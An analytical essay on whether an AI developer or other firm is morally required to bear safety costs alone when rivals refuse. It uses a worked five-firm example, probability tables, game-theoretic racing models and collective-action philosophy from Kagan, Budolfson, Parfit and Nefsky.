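# Whether a firm must bear safety costs alone when doing so changes nothing for the common outcome

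## The question, two cases and the argument to be tested

Some safeguards protect the public only if most of an industry adopts them. A developer of artificial intelligence (AI) may test its systems for months before release, or a bank may refuse risky loans, but if competitors carry on as before, the danger to everyone else can stay about the same. The careful firm has then made a lone sacrifice, meaning it bears a safety cost that its rivals do not. Two fields address whether morality demands such a sacrifice. Philosophers of collective action ask what someone owes to a joint result that their own contribution will not bring about, and business ethicists ask how far competition loosens companies' duties.

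Executives have made this argument in public. Dermot Gleeson was chairman of Allied Irish Bank, which critics faulted for lending too much to developers before the crash of 2008. He later told the Irish parliament that "No bank could stop a bubble" and that, if his bank had stopped making new loans, competitors would have taken its customers within a week. Silver and Garofalo, in *Excusing Corporate Wrongdoing and The State of Nature*, quote the testimony as an example of a businessman citing competition when called to account for his firm's conduct, though they add that he was neither admitting a wrong nor quite asking for an excuse. Gleeson combined the claim that restraint would have achieved nothing with the claim that the bank would have lost its business. These claims need separate treatment because a firm can be right about one and wrong about the other.

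### Collective action problems

A collective goal is an outcome, such as a lower risk of disaster, that depends on what many firms do together. Such goals often run into a collective action problem, which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, define as a situation in which all agents would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes it is in its own interest to defect, or not do its part. They argue that AI companies could create this problem by racing. A company that spends less on safety can move faster, which lowers its rivals' expected ranking and gives them a motive to cut their own safety spending. The companies end up in much the same positions as before, but with more dangerous systems. Askell and colleagues present this as a pessimistic scenario and admit that it assumes at least a moderate advantage for whoever comes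 first, which the AI industry may or may not offer.

Askell and colleagues deliberately loosen an older definition, which the political theorist Jon Elster derived from Thomas Schelling. On Elster's version, each party does better by abstaining "regardless of what others do". Theirs requires only that each party does better by abstaining given what it expects the others to do. The difference matters here because the example below meets only the looser definition.

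A collective action problem among firms raises a moral question when their failure to cooperate hurts people outside the industry, as it does with pollution and would with an AI disaster. Sellers in a price war also face a collective action problem, but it raises no such question because their customers benefit from the lower prices.

### The shared-risk case

Five firms develop similar AI systems. Each can adopt a safeguard that costs it $100m a year. The yearly chance of a disaster is 2% if at least four firms adopt the safeguard and 10% otherwise. A disaster would cost society $100bn, of which $2bn would fall on each firm and the remaining $90bn on everyone else. The safeguard serves no other morally important goal. In particular, it does not make any firm's product safer for that firm's own users.

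Four safeguards cost $400m a year and cut the risk by 8 percentage points, which reduces society's expected losses by $8bn a year. The firms also gain if all five adopt. Each firm's expected loss falls from $200m a year (10% of $2bn) to $40m, a saving of $160m for the $100m it pays, so each is $60m better off. A firm that adopts alone pays the same $100m, but the risk stays at 10% for everyone.

What a firm should do, if it looks only to its own accounts, depends on how many rivals adopt:

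| Rivals that adopt | Firm's expected yearly cost if it adopts | Firm's expected yearly cost if it does not | Cheaper for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | $300m | $200m | Not adopting, by $100m |
| 3 | $140m | $200m | Adopting, by $60m |
| 4 | $140m | $40m | Not adopting, by $100m |

In a pure prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all do worse if everyone defects than if everyone cooperates. The middle row breaks that pattern. A firm that knows exactly three rivals have adopted gains by becoming the fourth, because without its contribution the industry would miss the collective goal. The shared-risk case is therefore a threshold game, and it counts as a collective action problem only as long as each firm expects not to be in that row.

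The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* calls this structure the voter's dilemma. Each supporter of a candidate would rather stay at home unless their own vote would decide the election, so defection "does not quite dominate cooperation". An equilibrium is an outcome from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. A game like this has two kinds: either nobody contributes or just enough players do, which with the figures above means no adopters or exactly four.

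Five adopters are not an equilibrium, because any one of them could drop out and save $100m without raising the risk. A fifth safeguard does as little for the collective goal as a first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* makes the same point about collective goods in general: one more payment will not make an inadequate supply adequate, and a person can enjoy an adequate supply without paying. A firm that skips the safeguard while four rivals pay is free riding, that is, benefiting from a scheme without paying its share. If every rival has refused, there is no scheme to benefit from, so the complaint against a free rider does not obviously apply.

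The game changes if everyone knows that one of the five will never adopt. Each of the other four now loses $60m by dropping out when the remaining three adopt, so none is tempted to exploit the rest. Game theorists call this structure a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. A firm that holds back in a stag hunt does so because it doubts that the others will adopt.

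The threshold matters a great deal. Suppose each safeguard took 1.6 percentage points off the risk. Five of them would still bring it down to 2%, and each firm would still gain $60m if all adopted. But whatever the others did, adopting would cost a firm $100m and save it only $32m of its own expected losses, so this would be a true prisoner's dilemma with five players. A lone adopter would nevertheless spare society $1.6bn a year in expected losses. A firm can therefore say that its payment would achieve nothing only where the benefits are "lumpy", the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry's term for goods of which nobody gets much until enough people contribute, or where something else cancels the payment's effect.

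### The mixed case

Now suppose that the firm has 30 million users and that the same safeguard, at the same price, also cuts deaths among them from 30 a year to 10, whatever rivals do. Each user's yearly risk of death falls from one in a million to one in three million, and the firm pays $5m for each death prevented. If the firm adopts the safeguard alone, the chance of an industry-wide disaster is still 10%.

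On these numbers the payment is not pointless, though that does not show that the firm must pay. Many real safeguards are probably mixed to some degree, since Askell and colleagues write that careless development can harm both the users of AI systems and the wider public.

### Four verdicts on the firm that does not pay

Suppose that the firm declines. People often say that such a firm is "off the hook", which could mean several things.

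The firm may have done wrong by not paying. Calling a payment required means that not making it would be wrong. Or the firm may have been justified, in which case it did not, all things considered, act wrongly. Or it may have been excused, in which case it acted wrongly but should not be blamed. Silver and Garofalo distinguish justification from excuse in this way, while noting that scholars disagree about the details. Their example of an excuse is a woman who poisons someone's tea with a spoonful from a bag that another person had labelled "sugar". She has done wrong, but nobody can infer from this that she meant any harm.

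The last possibility is that paying would have been admirable but optional. Philosophers call such acts supererogatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) roughly defines them as morally good although not strictly required. J. O. Urmson, whose 1958 article opened the modern debate, had in mind cases like a soldier throwing himself on a grenade to save others.

Excuse is the verdict that philosophers find hardest to keep distinct from the others. Kelly (2018), in *What Is an Excuse?*, disputes Peter Strawson and R. Jay Wallace's view that an excuse shows that no ill will or disregard lay behind the act. She objects that this view makes excused wrongdoing only apparent and turns excuse into a kind of justification. Her own examples are people who act intentionally, and for reasons that others can criticise, but who deserve less blame than usual or none, such as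 a parent under strain who yells at a child and a soldier who shoots a civilian on a superior's orders. A firm that skips a safeguard to save money is closer to these people than to the woman with the tea, because it knows what it is doing. Kelly also holds that an excuse can be partial.

Whether the firm was justified or excused matters to the people who bear the risk. They have no complaint against the firm if it was justified, but if it was excused, in Kelly's sense, it may still have wronged them, even though blame would be inappropriate or should be milder.

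The optional verdict overlaps with justification, since a firm that omits a supererogatory act has not done wrong. But it adds the claim that paying would have been good, which needs defending in the shared-risk case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry traces the praise for supererogatory acts either to the good states of affairs they create or to the virtue they reveal. A lone safeguard that leaves the risk at 10% creates no good state of affairs, so anything admirable about it must lie in the firm's character or motives, if a company can have such things. A critic could equally call it a waste of $100m. The mixed case raises no such doubt, because paying saves 20 lives a year.

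### The argument

In the shared-risk case a firm that does not pay can defend itself as follows:

1. The collective goal is the only moral reason to pay.
2. Paid alone, the cost does nothing for that goal.
3. Nobody is required to bear a serious cost that does nothing for the only goal that speaks for it.

So the firm is not required to pay.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them. Premise 1 is plainly false in the mixed case, where protecting the lives of the firm's users is a separate reason to adopt the safeguard. In the shared-risk case, the description of the safeguard is meant to make Premise 1 true, but a critic can still look for reasons that do not depend on the safeguard's effects, such as the firm having promised to adopt it.

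The example stipulates premise 2 by setting the threshold at four adopters and having every rival refuse. This settles the factual question in the firm's favour, so only the moral question remains. Actual firms seldom know this much. They may not know where the threshold lies or how likely they are to be the fourth adopter, and their adoption may influence a rival or a regulator. A firm that applies the argument to its own situation has to show that its payment would have no effect.

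Premise 3 is the moral principle, and it is quite intuitive. Few people would say that a villager must spend the night carrying sandbags to a levee that is certain to give way by morning. The word "serious" matters, because $100m a year could ruin one developer and barely show in the accounts of another. The second developer would need a stronger principle, on which even cheap contributions are optional when they achieve nothing. The harder challenge is the view that someone can have a duty to do their part whether or not it achieves anything.

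Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion covers only the duty to pay alone. The firm might still have to support a law that binds all five developers, or make a conditional commitment, which is a public promise to bear the cost if enough others do. Such a promise would risk wasting much less than $100m.

A firm that loses this argument can still grant that it has a duty but reply that the duty gives way when keeping it means falling behind competitors who ignore it. *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure* gives the example of a small business that takes much of its income in cash, as do competitors who underreport theirs. If margins are slim, the owner may be unable to pay the full tax without running at a loss. Her defence rests on what compliance would cost her, whether or not her taxes are too small to matter. Kavka argues that it can be permissible to violate moral rules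 that others are violating, to avoid an unfair disadvantage, but that the conditions for this are quite restricted in business. The idea goes back to Thomas Hobbes. Silver and Garofalo report that, among its modern users, Green holds that agents in Hobbes's lawless "state of nature" are justified, while Heath holds that they are excused.

For an AI developer, the disadvantage would come mainly from displacement, in which a careful firm loses customers, staff or its technical lead to less careful rivals. A developer can still make the plea in the mixed case, where premise 1 fails. It could admit that it owes its 30 million users the safeguard and still say that it cannot afford to install it while rivals spend the same $100m on faster chips.

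## What it means for one firm's sacrifice to have no effect

Premise 2 holds that a safeguard does nothing for the collective goal if only one firm pays for it. This is true by stipulation in the shared-risk case, but a real firm that calls its payment useless may mean only that the payment would probably achieve nothing, or that its effect would be too small for anyone to notice. Both claims are weaker than premise 2. A slim chance of preventing a disaster has some value, as does a certain but tiny reduction in risk, so a firm that relies on either claim still has to compare the benefit with the cost.

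### The chance of being pivotal

A contribution is pivotal if the industry would miss the collective goal without it. In the shared-risk case, a firm's safeguard is pivotal when exactly three of its four rivals adopt. Suppose the firm must decide before it knows what its rivals will do, and thinks each will adopt independently with probability q. Any of the four rivals could be the one that doesn't adopt, and each of these outcomes has probability q³(1−q), so the firm is pivotal with probability 4q³(1−q). A pivotal safeguard cuts the risk from 10% to 2%, which reduces society's expected losses by $8bn a year, including $160m of the firm's own.

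| Chance that each rival adopts (q) | Chance that the firm is pivotal | Expected yearly benefit to society | Part of it that goes to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.36% | $28.8m | $0.6m |
| 15.5% | 1.26% | $101m | $2m |
| 30% | 7.6% | $605m | $12m |
| 50% | 25% | $2bn | $40m |
| 75% | 42% | $3.4bn | $68m |
| 90% | 29% | $2.3bn | $47m |
| 99% | 3.9% | $310m | $6m |

The safeguard costs $100m, or 1.25% of $8bn, so society gains on average if the firm's chance of being pivotal is above 1.25%. The chance reaches that level when q is about 0.155. At q = 0.1, the safeguard costs more than its expected benefit to society. Above about q = 0.997, the chance falls below 1.25% again, because all four rivals are so likely to adopt that a fifth safeguard would almost certainly be wasted.

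The firm's own share of the benefit never reaches $100m. To gain from adopting, the firm would need a 62.5% chance of being pivotal, and the formula gives at most 42%. On these assumptions, a firm that considers only its own finances will never adopt, although society would gain if it did over most of the range.

The firm may also be unsure where the threshold lies. Suppose all four rivals have refused, but the firm sees a 2% chance that the experts are wrong and that a single safeguard would bring the risk down to 2%. The expected benefit is then $160m, more than the cost. A lone payment is worth making unless the firm is almost 99% sure that it would fail.

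People's beliefs about whether their own contribution matters seem to affect what they do. McBride (2009) ran an experiment in which subjects could contribute to a good that they would receive only if total contributions reached a threshold. Their choices did not fit the theory that people maximise their expected payoff, but they contributed more when they thought their contribution was more likely to decide the outcome. If executives behave like these subjects, an industry in which everyone says that one firm cannot matter will have fewer firms adopting safety measures as a result.

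The formula assumes that rivals decide independently, which is doubtful because they read the same research, answer to the same regulators and copy each other's policies. Suppose instead that either all four rivals adopt the safeguard or none does, with even odds. Each rival still has a 50% chance of adopting, but the firm's own choice never changes the outcome, so the expected benefit of its safeguard drops from $2bn to nothing.

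Dependence between rivals' decisions can also raise the expected benefit. Suppose there is a one-in-eight chance of a scare that makes each rival 80% likely to adopt, and that without a scare none will. Each rival's overall chance of adopting is then only 10%, but the firm has a 5.1% chance of being pivotal, compared with 0.36% if rivals decided independently. The expected benefit is about $410m instead of $28.8m. A firm therefore has to estimate the chance that exactly three rivals will adopt, not just each rival's average chance of adopting.

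### Kagan's argument and Budolfson's reply

The claim that a small chance of a large effect can be reason enough to act is familiar from a debate about consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. Critics say that a consequentialist cannot condemn buying a factory-farmed chicken, because no shop changes its orders over one bird. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, answers with the example of a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens for every 25 he sells. Most purchases change nothing. But a customer who does not know the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more birds, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is that one more chicken suffers. This holds for any size of crate, because a bigger crate makes each purchase less likely to trigger an order but makes the order larger in the same proportion.

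On this reasoning, the expected effect of one act equals the average effect of all the acts together. Four safeguards are worth $8bn, an average of $2bn each. The expected benefit of one firm's safeguard equals that average at q = 0.5, but is about a seventieth of it at q = 0.1.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, explains how such a gap can arise. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. A customer who knows these facts also knows that sales will almost certainly not land exactly on this tipping point. The chance is far below the 1 in 5,000 needed for one purchase to cause, on average, one extra shirt. Budolfson argues that meat and electricity supply chains have similar buffers, because producers and shops keep some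 slack that absorbs any single customer's choice. In his view, the most important factor is how far the current situation is from the nearest tipping point.

Kagan says that his argument assumes the customer has no special information. He imagines reliable informants phoning to prove to him that orders go up only at multiples of 25 and that the shop will sell exactly 66 chickens that day, not counting his own. A 67th purchase would then trigger no additional order, and Kagan concedes that consequentialists would have no objection to it, leaving aside any influence on other people. He and Budolfson therefore disagree mainly about how much people usually know. In the shared-risk case, the firm has this kind of information, because it knows that there are no other adopters.

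AI developers are better placed than shoppers to know such things. A developer with four serious rivals can read their published policies and hear their executives speak. This strengthens Budolfson's point about evidence, but the evidence may favour paying. If three rivals have already adopted safeguards and the fourth has refused, one more safeguard is worth $8bn, four times the average.

The blog post *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) replies differently to arguments like Budolfson's. It argues that the best reasons for an individual consequentialist not to bother are equally reasons for consequentialists as a group not to bother, so the individual and collective verdicts do not conflict. This may be right about shoppers facing a large buffer, if breaching it would take more sacrifice than it was worth. But it does not fit the shared-risk case, where four safeguards would cost $400m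 and save $8bn. The firms together plainly ought to adopt them, and one firm's only reason to hold back is that the others will hold back too.

Kagan rejects crediting each contributor with an equal share of the joint result, using an example much like the five developers. Five people together save 25 lives, though four could have done it without the fifth. Equal shares would credit each with five lives, which could justify the fifth person in joining the group and leaving someone else to die. By the same method, a fifth adopter in the shared-risk case would get credit for $1.6bn in benefits from a safeguard that changed nothing.

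### Effects too small to notice

Suppose there is no threshold and a safeguard adopted by one firm alone lowers the yearly risk of disaster from 10% to 9.8%. Nobody could detect this by watching, since it amounts to two fewer disasters in a thousand years. But it reduces the expected yearly loss from a $100bn disaster by $200m, twice the price of the safeguard, so the firm would be wrong to say the safeguard has no effect.

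Philosophers find small effects hardest to handle when the only thing at stake is how someone feels. Kagan describes a torture machine with a thousand switches, each controlled by a different person. Flipping one switch raises the current too little for the victim to feel, but flipping all thousand causes terrible pain. If an unfelt change in the current is not a harm, then none of the thousand people seems to harm the victim.

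Kagan replies that such a machine could not exist. Asked whether he is in pain, the victim says no when all the switches are off and yes when all are on, so at some point one more switch must change his answer. Flipping a switch therefore risks making a difference he can feel, just as buying a chicken risks triggering an order. Budolfson notes that Julia Nefsky has raised serious objections to the claim that every collective action case has such thresholds. That dispute does not help the firm in the example much, because a disaster mostly destroys lives and property, and a change in the chance of losing them matters whether or not anyone feels it.

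### How one firm's choice can change its rivals' choices

The calculations above treat the rivals' decisions as fixed, so that the firm can only guess at them. Its own adoption might change them. Askell and colleagues give a condition for when a company would find it rational to cooperate with one other. Let p be the probability it assigns to the other company's cooperating. Its payoff is a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects while the other cooperates, and d if both defect. It is rational to cooperate if

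p·a + (1−p)·b > p·c + (1−p)·d

The left side is what the company can expect from cooperating and the right side is what it can expect from defecting.

Suppose that in the shared-risk case two firms have adopted, a third never will, and two are undecided. The industry now needs both undecided firms to adopt. Each one's expected yearly payoff is −$140m if both adopt (a), −$300m if it adopts alone (b), and −$200m if it doesn't adopt, whatever the other does (c and d). The condition for adopting then reduces to p > 0.625, where p is the probability that the other firm adopts. If each thinks the other is only 50% likely to adopt, neither will, although both would be better off if both did.

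If one firm adopts first, publicly and in a way that it cannot easily reverse, the other firm's p rises to 1, and it saves $60m a year by following. The first firm's apparently lone sacrifice then brings the industry to its goal. For games in which one side moves first, Askell and colleagues therefore replace p with the chance that the second agent cooperates given that the first has. They add that being open about one's intentions can raise the other side's trust, and that trust and distrust both tend to reinforce themselves.

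The first firm to adopt the safeguard may also make it cheaper for others. If its engineers publish a method that cuts the remaining firm's cost to $50m, that firm needs to be only a little over 31% confident that enough others will adopt the safeguard.

A public first move works best when every firm is needed. If all five are undecided and one adopts, only three of the other four need to follow, and each would rather be the one that stays out. Askell and colleagues make an exception for such situations, which they call anti-coordination games, because a firm that grows more confident that the others will act has less reason to act itself. They also warn that firms may misread each other and that it may be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement. But they note that firms usually interact repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier than in a single round.

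A firm that fails to meet the condition would lose money by cooperating, but that does not mean it may refuse. The condition matters to premise 2 because it helps predict how a rival will respond to the first firm's payment, and that response is one of the payment's consequences. The first of the two undecided firms would need a 62.5% chance of being followed to break even, while society would need a chance of only slightly more than one in 80.

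Formal models of AI competition differ on how much one developer's restraint would lead others to hold back. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) starts with a race in which each lab puts half of its effort into research and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If one lab cuts its research to almost nothing, its rivals reduce theirs from 50% to 35% and the probability falls to 57%. If a common rule made every lab cut as deeply, it would fall to 6%. Acting alone, the lab lowers the probability by 18 percentage points, which is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions and are not a forecast, but they show that a firm cannot infer premise 2 just because joint action would work much better.

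*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes two firms that adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate. Their shared interest in avoiding disaster can lead both to hold back. But there is always another equilibrium in which both race, even if safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can. A firm that slows down in that equilibrium should not expect the other to do the same.

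### When a lone sacrifice makes things worse

If Dermot Gleeson's bank had refused to lend to property developers, and its competitors had lent them the same money instead, the bubble would have been no smaller. Philosophers use the term pre-emption for cases where someone else would have done the harmful thing anyway. Venkatesh, in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, notes that recent work has concentrated on acts whose impact may be too tiny to count. Pre-emption is a separate problem. The loans a large bank declines to make are not tiny, but declining them has no effect if another bank makes them instead.

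Displacement can even raise the risk. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of invented dilemmas for testing AI systems, includes a scenario in which a company has just launched a model that criminals could use for cyberattacks or biological threats. Its main competitor will release a similar model next month. If one company enforces strict safeguards while the other quietly loosens its own, most of the high-paying malicious users move to the laxer company. The careful company loses money, and the danger stays high. The danger could grow if the laxer company used its new revenue to build more powerful systems faster.

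In the shared-risk case, a small amount of displacement can turn a safeguard's net gain for society into a loss. At q = 0.3, a $100m safeguard brings society an expected benefit of $605m, a net gain of $505m. If the customers and staff who leave the careful firm raise the risk from 10% to 10.5% whenever the industry misses its goal anyway, the net gain shrinks to about $47m. If they raise it to 10.6%, society loses about $45m. In the mixed case, displacement also moves some users away from the one product that protects them.

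A firm that could show this would have a better defence than premise 2 gives it, because paying would harm the collective goal and nobody could ask it to pay for that goal's sake. But the claim is hard to check, and it suits the firm that makes it. Every firm in an industry can say that its rivals are less careful, and they cannot all be right. The harm from displacement also has to exceed the good the safeguard might do by influencing rivals, and the same public announcement can produce both effects.

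### Whether AI competition is a race

The harm from displacement depends partly on what a developer gains by being ahead. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about risk, described in TIME in 2023 the worry that if a safer lab pauses, a more reckless one may decide everyone's future. She argues that this reasoning relies too heavily on the analogy with arms races. A country can hope to win an arms race, but the winner of a race to build advanced AI may be the AI itself. She compares developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person considers sprinting because another might, and is confident of doing it more carefully. She says whether that is sensible depends on, among other things, how much safer it is to go slowly, how bad it is to come second and how the others respond.

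*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes some of these factors in a model of two states. Each state either pauses or races towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at virtually all economically relevant work. A state that wins by racing runs a 15% risk of a catastrophe that hits both sides. The model measures the harm from that catastrophe, C, relative to the value of winning safely, which it sets at 1.

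The formulas give two thresholds for C when two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all contest, at the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty in the examples. Below about 1.6, each state does best by racing, whatever the other does. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each does best by copying the other, so the outcome is stable if both pause or if both race. Above about 8.9, each does best by pausing, even if the other races.

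The effect of a lone pause would depend on the range. Below 1.6, the rival keeps racing whether or not the other pauses. In the middle range, a visible pause can persuade the rival to pause too, much as one undecided firm persuaded the other in the example above. Roussel and colleagues find that displacement of the technical lead is also possible when one state is ahead, in an outcome they call "Subversion". The leader pauses because it fears catastrophe, and the laggard races because the leader's caution gives it a chance to overtake.

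Other authors disagree about which of these situations applies. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that states pursuing superintelligence face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma, because a race would heighten the risks of great power war and loss of control. The title of Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* mentions only the prisoner's dilemma, but Roussel and colleagues say the paper combines both views in one model.

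This work is mostly about states, and a company's position is probably closer to a true race. A state that races puts its whole population at risk, whereas each developer in the shared-risk case bears only $2bn of a $100bn loss, so C looks smaller to the developer relative to the prize. Grace similarly says that it may matter little to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, but a great deal to the researchers and investors involved. Roussel and colleagues, in a paper that has not been peer reviewed, also expect adding players to leave less room for a stable pause.

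Askell and colleagues, however, cite research suggesting that companies that enter a market late often do better than the pioneers, because they can learn from the leader's work and face less uncertainty about customers and regulation. If that holds for AI, a careful developer gives up less by slowing down, and its rivals gain less from its absence. An executive who says "if we stop, someone worse will win" is therefore claiming that there is something to win, that the rival would win it, and that the rival would handle it worse.

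### Whether correlated decisions count as an effect

Firms with similar leaders, finances and advisers may reach the same decision without influencing one another. Suppose a firm thinks each rival is 30% likely to adopt a safety measure if the firm adopts it and 10% likely if the firm does not, purely because they think alike. Should the firm count that difference as an effect of paying for the measure?

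On causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its choice would cause. The firm's adoption does not cause its rivals to adopt, so the firm has to use the probability it currently assigns to their adopting. If it expects to decline, that probability will be close to 10%, and the safeguard is worth about $29m. On evidential decision theory, an agent weighs outcomes by how likely they are given its choice. The industry has an 8.4% chance of reaching the threshold if the firm adopts and a 0.01% chance if it declines, a difference worth about $670m. Even after subtracting the firm's own $100m and the $80m its rivals would be expected to spend on extra safeguards, adopting looks like a good choice.

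Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) applies evidential reasoning to agents too far apart to affect each other. An agent that spends on something everyone values gets evidence that similar agents are doing the same. Free riding stops being attractive, because an agent that keeps its money has to expect the others to keep theirs. Forethought adds that even a 1% correlation could matter a great deal across huge numbers of agents. In an industry of five firms, the correlation would have to be fairly strong to matter.

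A firm's choice may well be weaker evidence about other firms than it looks. A firm that has already examined its own finances and motives has most of the evidence about similar firms before it chooses, and its final decision adds little. Premise 2 is also about what a payment does for the collective goal, and a payment that is only evidence that other firms will pay does nothing for that goal in the ordinary sense. An evidentialist can reply that a firm choosing under uncertainty should care about how things are likely to turn out given its choice. On that view, it is at least rational for a firm that cares about the goal to pay, but it is less clear whether the firm also has a duty to the people at risk, since its refusal would not have caused any other firm to refuse.

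These points don't support an objection to premise 2 in the shared-risk case. Once the firm knows that all four rivals have refused, it can learn nothing more about their decisions from its own, and the expected benefit of paying is zero on either theory.

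## Whether a contribution that achieves nothing can be required

Premise 3 holds that nobody is required to bear a serious cost if the only reason to bear it is a goal that it does nothing to advance. To test this, suppose the firm in the shared-risk case knows that its four rivals will not adopt the safeguard, whatever the firm does.

One reason to doubt premise 3 is that all five firms can appeal to it. Each refuses to pay and correctly points out that its payment would have been wasted. Society then goes without a reduction in expected losses of $8bn a year, which would have cost the firms $400m. It is hard to explain this failure if no firm acted wrongly.

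Pinkert (2015), in *What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)*, illustrates the problem with Ann and Ben, who own factories on the same river. Waste from either factory would kill all the fish and ruin a fishing community of 100 people. Each factory has 100 workers, and an owner who produces cleanly while the other pollutes will go out of business. So 300 people keep their livelihoods if both owners produce cleanly, 200 if both pollute, and 100 if only one does. Each owner would pollute regardless of what the other did, and both know this.

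Pinkert thinks that whenever a group fails to bring about the best outcome it could have, a moral theory should find something objectionable about at least one member, unless something like innocent ignorance explains the failure. He calls this requirement "On-the-hook". The objectionable fact need not be a wrong act, so On-the-hook and premise 3 could both be true. Some philosophers would resist the requirement altogether. According to Campbell and Torpman's (2024) summary in *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change*, Budolfson argues, against Derek Parfit and others, that people who all follow morality can sometimes do worse together than if they had followed something else.

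Kagan thinks people rarely know for certain that they cannot make a difference. Pinkert replies that sellers in some markets do know this. A rich warlord who arms child soldiers will buy about the same number of weapons over a wide range of prices, so each dealer knows that if it turns down a sale, another dealer will make it.

### Act consequentialism

Act consequentialism is the view that each agent ought to do whatever has the best consequences. Under this view, the lone firm is not required to make its payment, because the payment has a cost and no benefit. If the money could do good elsewhere, the firm is forbidden to make the payment. For example, at the mixed case's price of $5m for each death prevented, spending $100m a year elsewhere would save 20 lives a year.

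This does not entitle the firm to keep the money. If it could save 20 lives with the $100m, act consequentialism requires it to do that, or something better. A firm that relies on the theory to avoid paying for the safeguard would have to show that keeping the $100m as profit was the best available use of it.

### Acts that are wrong because of what a group does

Parfit argues in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it is a mistake to consider only the effects of single acts. In one of his cases, X tricks someone into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes, and Y kills him painlessly before it takes effect. The victim would still have died if just one of them had acted differently. Parfit concludes that both act wrongly, because together they harm the victim. On his view, an act that makes nobody worse off by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts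 that together harm people.

This seems to challenge premise 3 directly. X did wrong even though X's restraint would have saved nobody. The lone firm's restraint would also save nobody, and the five firms together expose the public to a risk they could have reduced.

Whether the principle applies to the firm depends on who belongs to the group. Parfit defines the group that does the harm as the smallest one whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. The word "smallest" excludes bystanders such as Fred Astaire, since the victim would also have survived if X, Y and Astaire had all acted differently. In the shared-risk case, any four of the five firms could have brought the risk down, so there are five smallest groups, each leaving out a different firm. Parfit notices the same difficulty in a case where five people stand on a platform to save a hundred miners when four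 would have been enough, and he says his definition needs a further claim to deal with it. One could fix this by counting a firm as a member if it belongs to any of the smallest groups, which would include all five firms.

Even with this repair, the example of X and Y may not show much about the firm. X poisons someone and Y kills him, and most people would condemn both without appealing to a principle about groups. X and Y also have nothing important to lose by holding back. Ann's situation is a better test. Suppose she would gladly produce cleanly if Ben did, but Ben refuses. She and Ben are still the smallest group that could have saved the fish. If belonging to that group made her pollution wrong, she would have to close her factory and put 100 people out of work, without helping anyone in the fishing community.

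Parfit's more cautious principle for joint benefits applies to people who would benefit others if enough of them acted in a certain way, and would benefit those others most if they all did. Each of them ought to act in that way if each knows these facts and believes that enough of the others will do so. In his example, a thousand altruists each have a pint of water, and a cart will carry the water to a thousand thirsty men in the desert, who will share it equally. A hundred altruists have already poured in their pints. Parfit argues that the other nine hundred should add theirs, even though no man would notice an extra thousandth of a pint. The lone firm does not meet the belief condition, because it knows that too few of its rivals will adopt the safety measures.

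The firm's duty therefore seems to depend on whether skipping the safeguard counts as taking part in a harm or as failing to take part in a benefit. Both descriptions seem to fit, because a developer that releases a dangerous system exposes people to a risk, and installing a safeguard would protect them. It would be odd if a duty to spend $100m depended on which description someone chose.

Parfit also says that a person who has done the best act available should ask whether they belong to a group that could have done better. If they could have persuaded the group to do better, they ought to have. This could require the firm to lobby its rivals, unless it knows that they would refuse. Lobbying would be much cheaper than the safeguard.

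*The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* argues against Eggleston's view that Parfit's principle commits him to accepting that mere participation can matter morally. If participation did matter in itself, the firm would have a reason to pay just to leave the group. Its reason would be to avoid complicity, which is separate from the collective goal.

Frank Jackson thinks consequentialists make no mistake when they judge an act by its own effects. In his 1987 essay "Group Morality", he assesses what a group does separately from what its members do. On this approach, the five firms can act wrongly together while each acts rightly. The group's wrongdoing might matter to a legislator deciding whether to regulate the industry, but it does not give the lone firm a duty to pay.

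Pinkert has two worries about views of this kind. First, if the wrong belongs only to the group, nobody can reproach any member, but if it also counts against the members, it counts against Ann, who is willing to contribute, because of Ben's refusal, which she can do nothing about. Second, he doubts that just any collection of agents can have moral obligations. Five competitors who have never agreed on anything are not obviously a group in the required sense.

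### Helping without making a difference

Julia Nefsky rejects the assumption, usual among philosophers, that an act can help to bring about an outcome only if it makes a difference to it. She observes in *Featured Philosop-her* (2016) that people sometimes think their vote makes real progress towards a candidate's victory without thinking that it will change the result. She believes they are right about something important.

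Fanciullo's *What Is the Point of Helping?* sets out Nefsky's condition for helping. An act that could be part of what causes an outcome could help to bring it about if and only if, at the time of acting, it is possible that the outcome will occur and also possible that it will fail to occur due, at least in part, to a lack of such acts. Otherwise the act is superfluous. Nefsky's example of a superfluous act is a driver adding coins to a parking meter that already has time on it until six, when parking becomes free. A police officer sees a time after six on the meter and doesn't write a ticket. The coins are part of the reason why, but the driver was never going to get a ticket for lack of coins.

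The lone firm's safeguard is superfluous because the industry's goal is already out of reach, not because it is already secure, as the driver's was. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, confirms that Nefsky's account gives no reason to act in either situation. The account therefore does not challenge premise 3, although it may well be the best-known defence of contributions that make no difference.

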